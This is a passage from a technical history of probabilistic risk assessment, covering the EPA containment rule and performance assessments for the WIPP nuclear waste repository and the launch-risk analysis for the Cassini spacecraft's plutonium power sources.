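The review group had therefore been right to doubt that fires and earthquakes were negligible. The elicitation procedure had made expert judgement easier to inspect, but at Peach Bottom the choice between two groups of earthquake specialists still changed the mean by a factor of 25. The final report gave both sets of results without averaging them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission intended to use the study in its policy on severe accidents, and in June 1989 its research office appointed a special committee to review the second draft.

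## The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and its probability limits, from 1985

While the NRC was improving its reactor studies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote probability limits for nuclear waste repositories into federal regulations. The limits apply to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository 655 metres underground in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs WIPP, which takes only transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons programme. The waste is mostly clothing, tools, rags, sludge and soil contaminated with plutonium and other artificial elements heavier than uranium.

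The EPA, not the NRC, certifies the repository. The DOE must apply for recertification about every five years, and the main evidence in each application is an updated performance assessment. The latest decision is the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022).

### The containment rule

The EPA issued its disposal standards in 1985 as part 191 of its regulations. A federal court set them aside in 1987 because of faults in other provisions. In 1992 Congress restored the containment rule, which covers the total amount of radioactive material that escapes in the 10,000 years after disposal. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, a performance assessment must provide a reasonable expectation that this total has less than 1 chance in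 10 of exceeding the quantities in a table, and less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those quantities.

A plutonium atom and a strontium atom do not pose the same hazard, so the table has a separate limit for each radionuclide. Analysts combine them into one number, the normalised release:

R = Σ Qᵢ / (f × Lᵢ)

Qᵢ is the amount of radionuclide i that escapes, in curies (one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second). Lᵢ is the limit in the table, which for transuranic waste applies to each million curies of long-lived, alpha-emitting transuranic material in the repository. The factor f is the number of millions of curies of this material. An R of 1 is one "EPA unit". The rule requires the probability that R exceeds 1 to be below 0.1 and the probability that it exceeds 10 to be below 0.001.

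Suppose f is 3. The table allows 100 curies of plutonium-239, 10 of thorium-230 and 1,000 of strontium-90 per million curies, so the limits for this repository are 300, 30 and 3,000 curies. If 90 curies of plutonium-239, 6 of thorium-230 and 300 of strontium-90 escape, the normalised release is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 units.

The EPA chose the table's limits so that a repository for the waste from 100,000 tonnes of reactor fuel would cause no more than about 1,000 premature cancer deaths in 10,000 years. Because the limits are proportional to the inventory, a repository with more plutonium is allowed to release more of it. The containment rule also does not depend on who lives near the site, unlike the dose limits the EPA later wrote for Yucca Mountain.

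### Screening the checklist

For DOE's 1996 application, analysts built their scenarios from a FEP checklist. They started with about 1,200 entries that the Swedish nuclear regulator had collected from several national programmes. After they merged duplicates and removed entries that made no sense for WIPP, roughly 240 remained. The analysts then decided whether each one belonged in the calculation. They could leave an entry out for any of three reasons:

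- It was too unlikely. The EPA lets applicants ignore anything with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, such as the impact of a large meteorite.
- It would make too little difference. The waste at WIPP gives off some heat, for example, but not enough to affect the repository much.
- The regulations excluded it. Applicants need not consider people who deliberately dig for the waste, for instance.

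Analysts built the scenarios from the remaining events and processes. Every scenario included the processes that are certain to happen, such as the slow movement of the salt. The scenarios differed in whether uncertain events, such as drilling and potash mining, occurred.

The procedure leaves a record that reviewers can check entry by entry, which helps with known gaps, but it cannot reveal a hazard missing from every national list. The probability cut-off is one tenth of the 1-in-1,000 limit, so ten independent events just below the cut-off could together reach that limit if each caused a very large release. Analysts therefore need to consider the combined probability of the events they leave out.

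### Why drilling dominates

Salt under pressure creeps slowly into any open space, and at WIPP it will eventually enclose the waste. If nobody drills into the repository, the EPA expects no release at all. However, the site lies in the Delaware Basin, an oil and gas region, and a company that had forgotten the repository could drill through it. Waste could then escape in four ways:

- The drill brings up the waste it cuts through (cuttings), along with waste that the circulating drilling fluid wears off the sides of the hole (cavings).
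- If gas from corrosion and decay has raised the pressure in the repository above 8 megapascals, about 80 times atmospheric pressure, it can force more solid waste into the hole (spallings).
- At similar pressures, brine containing dissolved plutonium can flow up the hole within hours or days.
- After the drillers abandon the hole, contaminated brine can rise into the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of rock above the repository, and travel sideways to the site boundary.

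Nobody can predict how people will search for resources thousands of years from now, so the EPA's 1996 criteria for WIPP, part 194 of its regulations, prescribe what the applicant must assume. The applicant counts the deep holes drilled in the Delaware Basin during the previous 100 years and assumes that drilling will continue at the same average rate, at random times and places and with current methods. The most severe human intrusion it must consider is accidental, occasional drilling for resources.

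In 1996 this method gave 46.8 deep holes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The waste-filled rooms of the planned repository covered roughly 0.11 square kilometres, so about five holes would hit waste, and the chance that none would was below 1%. WIPP's compliance therefore depends more on how much radioactive material each hole releases than on whether anyone drills into the repository.

The convention stops applicants from assuming a conveniently low rate of future drilling, and regulators don't have to argue over a question that no evidence could settle. But future drilling remains uncertain. By DOE's 2019 application, the rate had about doubled, to 99 holes per square kilometre, because companies had drilled so many wells since 1996. That increase largely reflects the recent oil market and provides very little evidence about drilling in the year 9000.

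### The two-loop calculation

The dates and places of future drilling are aleatory, while the strength of decayed waste, the solubility of plutonium in brine and the permeability of the salt are epistemic. The calculation handles the two kinds of uncertainty in nested loops:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one value for each unknown input, using Latin hypercube sampling.
2. With those values fixed, it runs the slow physical models for a few reference cases, such as an undisturbed repository and a hole drilled after 1,000 years.
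3. In the inner loop, it draws a possible future at random. This specifies when and where people drill, whether each hole also hits pressurised brine below the repository, and how the drillers plug it. The computer estimates the release in that future from the reference cases.
4. It repeats the inner loop for thousands of futures and works out what fraction of them exceed each size of release. This produces one exceedance curve.
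5. It returns to the first step, draws a new set of inputs and produces another curve.

A much simpler repository shows how the loops work. Suppose drillers will hit the waste twice on average in 10,000 years, and the number of hits follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events. The probability of exactly n hits is e⁻² × 2ⁿ / n!. Each hit releases the same unknown amount, which the analysts consider equally likely to be 0.05, 0.2 or 0.8 EPA units.

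| Release per hit (units) | Hits needed to exceed 1 unit | Chance of exceeding 1 unit | Chance of exceeding 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.017 | about 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.0000002 |
| Mean of the three | | 0.20 | 0.00000007 |

Each of the first three rows gives two points on one exceedance curve. The mean curve averages the three probabilities at each release size. At 1 unit, the mean is 0.20, twice the limit of 0.1, so the repository fails. The median at 1 unit is 0.017, which would pass easily. At 10 units, all the curves are far below the limit of 0.001.

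The repository fails because of one value, 0.8, to which the analysts give a probability of one third. If experiments lowered that probability to 15%, and the other two values shared the rest equally, the mean would fall to about 0.096 and the repository would just pass.

Analysts cannot avoid the outer loop by using an average input. The average release per hit is 0.35 units, so three hits would exceed 1 unit, and the probability of that is 0.32. This is neither the mean nor the median of the three probabilities, and it doesn't show that the answer could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.59.

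### Statistical confidence in the mean

The 1985 rule did not specify how confident applicants had to be in an exceedance curve estimated by sampling. The EPA's 1996 criteria required at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets both limits. DOE can show this by repeating the whole outer loop with new random samples and comparing the results.

For example, suppose three repetitions give mean probabilities of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for exceeding 1 unit. Their average is 0.09, which is within the limit. But the standard deviation is 0.01, and with three repetitions the 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 × 0.01 / √3, or about 0.025, on each side of the average. Its upper end is 0.115, so the applicant has not yet shown compliance. Larger samples would narrow the interval.

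The criteria also require enough curves to give at least a 95% chance that the highest curve in the sample lies above the 99th percentile of all possible curves, at both 1 and 10 units. One randomly drawn curve has a 99% chance of falling below that percentile, so n independent curves all fall below it with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 299.

The confidence requirement covers only sampling error. If analysts assign the wrong distribution to the strength of the waste, a larger sample will make the result more precise but will not correct the error.

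### The 1996 assessment and the EPA's rerun

Sandia National Laboratories did the calculations for DOE. Meacham, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Sandia National Laboratories Performance Assessment Methodology for Long-Term Environmental Programs*, trace Sandia's work on waste disposal back to 1973. They list a demonstration assessment of WIPP in 1989 and full trial rounds in 1990, 1991 and 1992. The analysts had therefore practised the method several times before DOE applied for certification in 1996.

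The 1996 assessment had 57 uncertain inputs in the outer loop. The analysts drew three separate Latin hypercube samples of 100 sets each, which gave them 300 exceedance curves, one more than the 299 in the calculation above. Having three samples also let them estimate the confidence interval for the mean. For each of the 300 sets, they drew 10,000 futures, or 3 million in total.

All 300 curves met both limits, and the mean curve was below them by roughly a factor of ten or more. Almost all the calculated release was solid waste brought up by drilling, as cuttings, cavings or spallings. Brine and groundwater added little. One of the most important uncertain inputs was the shear strength of the decayed waste, which determines how much of it the drilling fluid can wear away. No one had a sample of waste that had decayed in salt for thousands of years, so the analysts used a range based on other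 weak materials.

An independent panel reviewed the models and found the spallings model inadequate. After DOE did further work, the panel accepted that the spallings volumes in the calculation were reasonable and might be too high.

The EPA questioned many of the input values, and in 1997 it required DOE to rerun the assessment with about two dozen of them changed. For example, DOE had assumed that a hole through the repository had an 8% chance of hitting pressurised brine underneath. The EPA replaced this figure with a range from 1% to 60%. It also had DOE widen the range for the strength of the waste. The new calculation gave releases up to three times as high, which were still well within the limits.

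The rerun was a useful test because it changed many inputs at once, and the regulator chose the new values. But it used largely the same models and scenarios as the original, so it tested parameter uncertainty far more thoroughly than model or completeness uncertainty.

The EPA certified WIPP in May 1998, with conditions on how DOE sealed the filled areas, checked the waste and marked the site. DOE had asked to assume that monuments and records would prevent 99% of drilling for about 600 years after active guarding of the site ended. The EPA refused because DOE had not obtained the estimate through a formal expert elicitation. The refusal made little difference to the result, since 600 years is only 6% of the 10,000-year period. The first waste arrived in March 1999.

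### Recertification and the dispute over borehole plugs

The EPA recertified WIPP in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. In the 2022 review, the EPA reran DOE's models itself and found that several of DOE's new assumptions had caused it to underestimate the releases.

One dispute was about how drillers seal abandoned holes. In the models, nothing escapes through a hole that has one continuous plug. DOE had estimated the frequency of such plugs from the whole New Mexico part of the Delaware Basin. For its 2019 application, it used only a smaller area where companies may lease land to mine potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. Drillers there must use continuous plugs to protect known reserves. This change raised the estimated probability of a continuous plug from 4% to 40%.

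DOE argued that the smaller area was a better guide because WIPP lies within it. The EPA replied that about 60% of the holes plugged there since 1988 had no continuous plug, presumably because the authorities often waive the requirement where there is no potash worth mining. DOE had found in 1996 that this was true of WIPP's location. The EPA's argument is stronger, because a future driller at WIPP would probably qualify for a waiver. The EPA told DOE to return to the old method or propose another for approval.

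The agencies also disagreed about chemistry. DOE assumed that plutonium in the brine was equally likely to take its more soluble or its less soluble form. The EPA concluded from published research that the more soluble form would predominate. It also found errors in DOE's chemical database that made the estimated dissolved concentrations of some elements too low by about a factor of ten, and it thought DOE had understated how much radioactive material could travel on colloids, tiny particles suspended in the brine.

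The table gives the EPA's results. It lists the releases that, according to the mean curve, have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 of being exceeded. The releases are in EPA units, so the limits are 1 and 10 respectively.

| Calculation | Release at probability 0.1 | Release at probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's 2019 assessment | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| With the old method for plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
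| With corrected solubilities | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| With corrected solubilities and colloids | 0.095 | 1.24 |
| With all the chemical changes | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| With the chemical changes and the old method for plugs | 0.167 | 1.77 |

With all the changes, the releases were about 2.4 times DOE's figures but still about a sixth of the limits. At a probability of 0.1, the combined increase was two thirds larger than the sum of the separate increases from the plugs and the chemistry. A likely reason is that more holes stay open and each one carries more plutonium. If the EPA had tested the changes only one at a time, it would have underestimated their combined effect.

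Another reason the EPA accepted the application was that DOE had made deliberately conservative assumptions about part of the repository. In February 2014 a waste drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory overheated and released radioactive material underground, and WIPP did not resume disposal until January 2017. DOE abandoned one contaminated area, Panel 9, and gave up plans to seal several others. For the 2019 assessment, it treated Panel 9 as if it were full of waste and assumed that empty tunnels would stay open to gas and brine for 10,000 years, although the salt will close them. The EPA considered this physically unrealistic, but its own calculations confirmed that it raised the calculated releases.

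The 2019 assessment therefore contained some errors that overstated the releases and others that understated them. The EPA told DOE not to use it as a baseline for later comparisons without correcting it.

### More panels and more plutonium

By March 2026 DOE had filled about 46% of the volume that Congress allows at WIPP, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal Panels* (2026). This took about eight disposal areas, or panels, although the original plan was to fit the whole volume into the equivalent of ten. The 2014 accident and unstable ground caused part of the shortfall.

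The EPA approved replacement panels 11 and 12 in July 2025. Don Hancock of the Southwest Research and Information Center, a longtime critic of the project, told the Albuquerque Journal that the agency should have used a fuller rulemaking process. In August 2026 DOE decided to dig panels 13 to 19. Its *Amended Record of Decision* (2026) extends disposal until about 2083, some 50 years longer than planned in 1997, and keeps the same limit on waste volume.

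If DOE spreads the same waste over a larger area, more drill holes will hit it, but each will pass through less of it on average. These effects cancel out for cuttings, so the expected release depends on the drilling rate, the width of the hole and the total volume of waste, but not on the area. Brine releases are harder to predict because they depend on how gas and water move between panels.

Sandia ran a new performance assessment for the seven panels, and the mean releases were below the limits. But DOE used the assessment for an environmental review, not to show the EPA that WIPP complies, so it does not establish whether the larger repository meets the containment rule.

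The waste is changing too. In 2024 the government decided to dilute 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium and bury it at WIPP. Radiation from plutonium breaks down brine and produces gas, which can raise the pressure that drives some of the releases. DOE added this process to its 2019 assessment because of an earlier batch of six tonnes. The extra plutonium would also raise the permitted releases, which are proportional to the factor f. Thirty-four tonnes of plutonium-239 has an activity of about 2 million curies, which would add about 2 to f.

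The chemical dispute has also continued. According to its *WIPP News*, the EPA still rejects data from experiments with plutonium and magnetite, an iron mineral, because the experimental conditions do not match the agreed model of the repository. It may accept some newer experiments with iron metal if Los Alamos answers its questions. The agency set 26 November 2026 as the deadline for DOE's next recertification application.

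New Mexico regulates the hazardous chemicals in the waste under a separate permit. On 4 December 2026 the state moved to revoke that permit, as ABC News reported in *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). The state objected to the slow removal of waste drums from Los Alamos, not to WIPP's performance over 10,000 years. The repository will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit.

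## Plutonium power sources in space, from the 1964 re-entry to Cassini

Sunlight at Saturn is about 1% as strong as at Earth, so spacecraft that travel far from the Sun often need another source of power. The United States has used radioisotope thermoelectric generators (RTGs) since 1961. An RTG contains plutonium-238, which gives off alpha particles as it decays. The fuel absorbs most of these particles and becomes hot. Thermocouples, pairs of different conductors joined at the ends, convert the temperature difference between the fuel and the outer case into electricity. An RTG has no chain reaction, so it cannot melt down as a reactor can. Half of the plutonium-238 decays in about 88 years, so the fuel loses only about 9% of its heat over a 12-year mission.

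Skin stops the alpha particles that plutonium emits, so plutonium is dangerous mainly when people breathe it in. Fine particles can stay in the lungs for decades and cause cancer. The risk of a launch therefore depends on how much fuel would escape in an accident and how much of it would be fine enough to inhale.

Designers intended the first RTGs to burn up on re-entry, scattering and diluting their fuel in the upper atmosphere, according to *Literature Review* (Shockley, 2023), a history of launch safety written for the NRC. This happened in April 1964, when a Navy navigation satellite failed to reach orbit. Its generator, SNAP-9A, released about 17,000 curies of plutonium-238. All the atmospheric weapons tests up to 1974 released about 9,000 curies of the same isotope, according to NASA figures that Friedensen cites in *How NASA Calculates Risk*, so the accident roughly tripled the total.

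Designers then switched to containers that would survive re-entry intact. In 1968 a weather satellite's launch failed, and crews recovered its two RTGs from the sea floor and reused the fuel. In 1970 the Apollo 13 lunar module carried an RTG back into the Pacific, with no measurable release. Later RTGs held the plutonium as ceramic pellets, which tend to break into large pieces instead of dust, and enclosed the pellets in iridium shells and graphite blocks.

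### Review before launch

In 1977 President Carter's directive PD/NSC-25 set out a review process for spacecraft carrying more than 20 curies of the most toxic radioactive materials. It had three main steps:

1. The Department of Energy (DOE), which supplied the RTGs, prepared a safety analysis report on the possible accidents, their probabilities and their consequences.
2. An Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, formed anew for each mission, checked the report, did some calculations of its own and wrote a safety evaluation.
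3. The agency running the mission asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for approval. The office's director could approve the launch or refer the decision to the President.

The panel originally had three coordinators, from safety offices at NASA, DOE and the Department of Defense that were outside the mission. Five subpanels of specialists helped them. The panel described the risk but did not recommend for or against a launch. Unlike the EPA's rule for WIPP, the directive set no numerical limit on the risk, so the White House had to judge whether the result was acceptable.

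The NRC could not approve or block a launch. The 1977 directive invited it only to observe the panel, and NASA's coordinator told Congress in 1986 that the NRC's observer attended meetings but stayed passive. A 1995 revision made the NRC a technical adviser. For Cassini, it agreed to participate actively in the panel and its subpanels and to supply contractors to help them, but it lacked the standing of the four coordinating agencies, which by then included the EPA, and did not run a subpanel. It became a full member only under the 2019 launch rules.

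### The Cassini calculation

Cassini, a mission to Saturn, carried three RTGs with 32.7 kilograms of plutonium dioxide, or about 402,000 curies. It also had 117 small heater units containing a little more plutonium. Its Titan IV rocket could not send it directly to Saturn, so NASA planned for the spacecraft to gain speed by flying past Venus twice, then Earth, then Jupiter.

NASA published an environmental impact statement in 1995 and revised the risk estimates two years later in *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Cassini Mission* (1997). The complete safety reports by DOE and the panel are not public. The revised calculation worked as follows:

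1. Analysts defined 19 accident cases, including explosions on the pad, failures during the climb and an accidental re-entry during the Earth flyby. They estimated a probability for each.
2. For launch accidents, a computer simulated how explosions, flying fragments and ground impacts would affect the RTGs. It repeated this thousands of times for each case, which gave a distribution for the amount of fuel released, its location and the size of the particles.
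3. Other models followed the plutonium through the air and soil, allowing for the weather, and calculated the doses people would receive over 50 years from breathing and eating it. The analysts made the conservative assumption that nobody would evacuate or clean up.
4. They converted the doses into expected cancer deaths. They counted even the smallest doses, instead of ignoring those below a cut-off.
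5. They multiplied the expected deaths by the probability of a release and added up the cases.

For example, the "late launch" segment runs from 206 seconds after lift-off until the spacecraft leaves Earth orbit. The chance of an accident that threatened the RTGs in this segment was 0.021, and about one such accident in ten would release fuel, so the chance of a release was 0.0021. A release would cause 0.044 cancer deaths on average, so the risk was about 92 deaths per million missions.

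The table gives NASA's results for the RTGs and heater units together. The 5th to 99th percentile columns show cancer deaths if a release occurs.

| Segment | Chance of a release | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Expected deaths per million missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 19,200 | 0.0034 | 0.0064 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Early launch | 1 in 1,490 | 0.00026 | 0.0078 | 0.082 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 55 |
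| Late launch | 1 in 476 | 0.00031 | 0.0082 | 0.044 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 92 |
| Earth flyby | 1 in 1.25 million | 7.4 | 94 | 120 | 320 | 450 | 98 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 357 | 0.0025 | 0.035 | 0.089 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 250 |

The figures for the whole mission can easily mislead. The flyby accounted for 39% of the expected deaths, but the 99th percentile of 0.92 deaths barely reflects flyby accidents, because if a release occurred, the chance that it would come from the flyby was only about 0.03%. For accidents before launch, the mean is above the 95th percentile because rare large releases contribute most of it.

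NASA left one known accident scenario out of the total. If controllers lost the spacecraft on its way to Saturn, it could drift around the Sun and hit Earth decades or even thousands of years later. NASA put the probability of this at 1 in 5 million and assumed it would do about as much harm as a flyby accident. At 120 deaths per accident, this would add about 24 deaths per million missions, or 10% of the total. The omission therefore mattered little if the probability was about right.

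### Two calculations instead of hundreds

The percentiles in the table reflect only variability (aleatory uncertainty), such as where the fuel lands. The analysts were also uncertain about facts such as how plutonium behaves in the body (epistemic uncertainty).

The standard method would have been a two-loop calculation like the one for WIPP. Loughin and Kampas (1998), in *Deconvolution of variability and uncertainty in the Cassini safety analysis*, explain that this was impractical because each risk calculation took too much computing. With 300 sets of inputs, as in the WIPP assessment, 19 accident cases would have required 5,700 calculations, each with its own simulations. Loughin and Kampas needed only two per case, or 38 in total.

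The first was the best-estimate calculation, in which the uncertain inputs stayed fixed and only the chance events varied. In the second, everything varied at once. The method treats each result of the second calculation as a best-estimate result, X, times an uncertainty multiplier, M:

Y = X × M, so log Y = log X + log M

If X and M are independent, the distribution of log Y is the convolution of the other two. The analysts know the distributions of X and Y, so they can work backwards to find the distribution of M, which is called deconvolution.

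The calculation is simplest when the distributions are lognormal. Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the best-estimate calculation and 1.0 when everything varies. Variances add, so the logarithm of the multiplier has a standard deviation of √(1.0² − 0.6²) = 0.8. The multiplier's 95th percentile is then 10^(1.645 × 0.8), or about 21. Moving the best-estimate exceedance curve to the right by a factor of 21 gives the 95% confidence curve, and moving it to the left by the same factor gives the 5% curve.

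The saving depends on the assumption that M is independent of the chance events, which may be false even within one accident case. For instance, uncertainty about how well iridium withstands heat matters much more if the RTG lands in burning propellant than if it lands in the sea. A multiplier also cannot change a release of zero, so analysts must deal separately with uncertainty about whether a container breaks at all.

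Wyss's 1996 Sandia paper, *An overview of the risk uncertainty assessment process for the Cassini space mission*, had compared the planned Cassini method with those developed for power reactors. A reactor study such as NUREG-1150 gives a separate risk estimate for every sampled set of inputs, so analysts can trace a bad result back to the inputs that caused it. Loughin and Kampas's multiplier shows how wide the uncertainty is but doesn't identify its sources.

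### How wide the uncertainty was

NASA's best estimate of the risk from the RTGs alone was 230 deaths per million missions. The uncertainty analysis gave a median of 220, a 5th percentile of 8.3 and a 95th percentile of 19,000. The 95th percentile is about 80 times the best estimate. NASA described the 5th percentile as about two orders of magnitude below the best estimate, but the difference is only a factor of 28.

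The best estimate averages over the weather and other chance events, but it lies near the median of the epistemic uncertainty. The mean over both must be much higher, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 19,000 alone contributes at least 950, four times the best estimate. If the distribution were lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile, its mean would be almost 9,000. This would still be a small risk, less than one death per hundred missions, but NASA's headline figure was not the kind of mean that the NRC uses for reactors.

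In *Cassini nuclear risk analysis with SPARRC*, Lockheed Martin's analysts wrote that they understood the risk of each segment "with a high level of confidence". That is hard to reconcile with the range for late launch, which spans a factor of about 30,000. They may have meant that they knew which accidents contributed most to the risk.

### Changes between 1995 and 1997

In 1995 NASA had published single estimates, without ranges, for an "expectation" case and a "maximum" case. The table compares the 1995 expectation estimates with the 1997 ones, in expected deaths per million missions. The last two columns cover only the RTGs, which accounted for over 90% of the total.

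| Segment | 1995 estimate | 1997 estimate | 1997 median (RTGs) | 1997 range, 5th to 95th percentile (RTGs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | none | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.076 to 420 |
| Early launch | 0.46 | 55 | 62 | 5.1 to 790 |
| Late launch | 0.37 | 92 | 73 | 0.41 to 13,000 |
| Earth flyby | 1,700 | 98 | 75 | 1.2 to 4,600 |
| Whole mission | 1,700 | 250 | 220 | 8.3 to 19,000 |

NASA called its overall assessments from 1995 and 1997 similar, since the total had fallen by a factor of only seven. But the early-launch estimate had risen by a factor of 120 and the late-launch estimate by a factor of 250, while the flyby estimate had fallen by a factor of 17. Both 1995 launch estimates were below the 5th percentile of the new ranges. If NASA had published ranges in 1995, they would have had to be very wide to include the 1997 estimates.

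Nearly all the change in the estimated risk came from new estimates of how much plutonium would escape and how many people it would harm. The probabilities of a release had hardly changed since 1995, when NASA put them at 1 in 1,100 for early launch, 1 in 476 for late launch and 1 in 1.3 million for the flyby.

The flyby was especially hard to analyse because Cassini would pass Earth at about 64,000 kilometres per hour, more than twice the speed of a satellite in low orbit. A re-entry at that speed would involve about five times as much energy per kilogram as one from low orbit. For the 1997 estimate, the analysts refined an event tree that modelled the fuel's descent through the atmosphere. They sampled the angle of re-entry, the altitude at which fuel escaped, the number of fuel modules that failed and whether the remaining modules hit rock or soil.

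*Probabilistic Analysis of the Inadvertent Reentry of the Cassini Spacecraft's Radioisotope Thermoelectric Generators* (Frank, 2000) surveyed the scenarios and gave examples of how to model their probabilities and the resulting releases. Frank emphasised uncertainty because the work required "large extrapolations" from existing knowledge. The drop in the flyby estimate therefore came from a more detailed model of conditions that nobody had reproduced in a test.

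The interagency panel did its own calculations, and its subpanels on launch accidents and re-entry both found a lower risk than DOE had. The launch subpanel's estimate was lower because it expected smaller releases. Overall, the panel reported no significant differences from the NASA and DOE results, according to *Power Sources for Deep Space Probes* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). This agreement is useful evidence against a large mistake in the calculations, but weaker evidence about the containers, because DOE's tests were the main source of data on how they fail.

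William Kastenberg and Richard Wilson did a final review for the White House. In *Risk of nuclear powered space probes* (2004), they describe a simple check on the flyby risk to one person. The chance that Cassini would hit Earth was around one in a million, and so was the chance that the released plutonium would then kill a given person. Because these probabilities are independent, they can be multiplied, and Kastenberg and Wilson put the individual risk below 1 in 100 billion. The NASA and DOE figure was 50 times lower because it allowed for fuel that stayed in its containers. The check shows that the conclusion about individual risk did not depend on the elaborate re-entry model. The total number of deaths is a separate matter, since a tiny risk to each of several billion people can still add up.

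### Kaku's objections

The best-known scientific critic was Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City University of New York who spoke at protests against the launch. Kaku's *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission* responded mainly to the 1995 statement but also discussed the April 1997 draft of the revision. He agreed that a serious accident was unlikely, but argued that NASA had understated both its probability and its consequences.

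Kaku's main complaint was that nobody had tested an RTG in a realistic explosion. In a launch accident, heat, shrapnel and blast pressure would strike at once. Burning propellant reaches about 2,360 °C, only 65 °C below the melting point of iridium, which weakens as it gets hotter. Even without the heat, titanium bullets fired at about 420 metres per second had broken through the containment, and fragments striking edge-on had ruptured some of the fuel shells at only 95 metres per second. Yet NASA's 1995 estimate of the maximum release in a launch accident was 28.7 curies, less than 0.01% of the plutonium. Kaku thought a release of 30% to 40% was more realistic.

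DOE replied that its tests of RTGs with explosions, impacts and high pressure covered the conditions of a real accident. The 1997 simulations also combined blasts, fragments and ground impacts. But separate tests cannot fully answer an objection about combined effects, and the large rise in NASA's launch estimates supports Kaku's suspicion that the 1995 figures were too low. His own figure of 30% to 40% had no test or calculation behind it either. In one argument for higher temperatures, he also wrongly inferred about 4,000 °C from the red colour of flames, although metal glows red below 1,000 °C.

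Kaku objected that NASA gave its results to three significant figures without error bars, which made guesses look like measurements. Alan Kohn, NASA's emergency preparedness officer for two earlier plutonium launches, likewise called the figures a "scientific wild-assed guess" in Mother Jones' *Cassini Controversy* (1997). The criticism was fair for the 1995 statement. NASA answered it in June 1997 by publishing the uncertainty ranges, which were very wide.

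He also accused NASA of ignoring the wind. In the 1995 statement, NASA estimated that one launch accident would contaminate about 0.2 square kilometres. The April 1997 draft cut the area for a flyby accident from 2,000 to 7.9 square kilometres, and the final version raised it to 15. NASA counted only land contaminated above an EPA screening level, so thinly spread plutonium could fall over a vast area without adding to the figure. The 1997 models did include wind and calculated doses beyond the contaminated area, but this does not explain why the flyby figure changed so much between versions.

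The dispute over the number of deaths was partly about what a "maximum" accident means. NASA estimated 2,300 deaths for the flyby in 1995 and 120 in 1997. For the 1995 estimate, it assumed that 4% of the plutonium reaching the ground would hit rock, 21% soil and 75% water, and it used average population densities. Kaku argued that these averages should be used to calculate the probability of an accident, not its worst consequences. In the worst case, he argued, all the fuel would hit rock and the wind would carry it over a large city. He concluded that 2,300 could be too low by a factor of 100, which would mean more than 200,000 deaths.

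Kaku was right that an average is not a maximum, but such an unlucky combination must also be given a lower probability. The 1997 analysis did this by sampling the conditions, and it put the 99th percentile for a flyby accident at 450 deaths. Worse accidents are still possible beyond that percentile. If one flyby accident in about 1,600 killed 200,000 people, it would add as many expected deaths as NASA calculated for all flyby accidents together. The published percentiles cannot rule this out, but Kaku did not show that such an accident was that likely.

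His remaining objections concerned the accident probabilities. He argued that event trees miss human error, design flaws and failures with a common cause, and he cited the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which the Reactor Safety Study had not predicted. The Titan IV had failed about once in 20 launches, and 3 of 23 earlier plutonium missions had failed. NASA estimated a 1 in 36 chance of a launch accident that would threaten the RTGs, which is not wildly different from this record, since not every rocket failure would threaten them.

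For the flyby, Kaku noted that most of NASA's one-in-a-million estimate came from micrometeoroids striking the spacecraft, although past missions had usually failed through human or technical errors. NASA addressed such errors by keeping Cassini on a course that would miss Earth by a wide margin and bringing it closer only from about 50 days before the flyby. A dead radio or a jammed instrument would leave it on the safe course. A fault could cause an impact only by pushing the spacecraft in almost exactly the wrong direction. GAO reports that independent experts checked the estimate and found it sound. The route design is a good reply to the general record of spacecraft failures, but a weaker one to the possibility of a wrong command during those last 50 days.

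Kaku also wanted NASA to fly smaller, solar-powered missions. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had concluded that solar panels large enough for Cassini would be too heavy to launch and would make the spacecraft hard to steer. Kaku replied that NASA could leave out some of the experiments. Another option was to launch in 2001 on a route that passed only Venus, which would have removed the risk of an Earth flyby. That would have required a new engine and about 20% more propellant, and returned only the minimum acceptable science. The choice depended on how much the extra science was worth, which a risk calculation cannot determine.

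Cassini launched on 15 October 1997 and passed Earth safely in August 1999. The safe flyby could not settle the argument either, because it would have been 99.9% likely even if the chance of hitting Earth had been 1 in 1,000 instead of about 1 in a million.

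## Expert panels, rival models and the dispute over validation, from 1992

NASA's estimate of the Cassini flyby risk fell sharply when analysts adopted a more detailed model of re-entry. Sampling the inputs of the first model more thoroughly would not have revealed its errors. Repository analysts face a harder version of this problem, because nobody now alive will live to see which model was right. During the 1990s they used panels of specialists to quantify model uncertainty, while several earth scientists argued that nobody could validate the models at all.

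### Four ways to handle rival models

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 metal containers and two models of corrosion fit the laboratory data equally well. In the gradual model, containers fail at a steady rate over the first 100,000 years. In the sudden model, no container fails for 100,000 years, and then all of them fail within the next 5,000 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the waste escapes soon after a container fails and decays too slowly to matter. A failure rate of one container per year exposes a nearby resident to 0.1 mSv a year, the legal limit.

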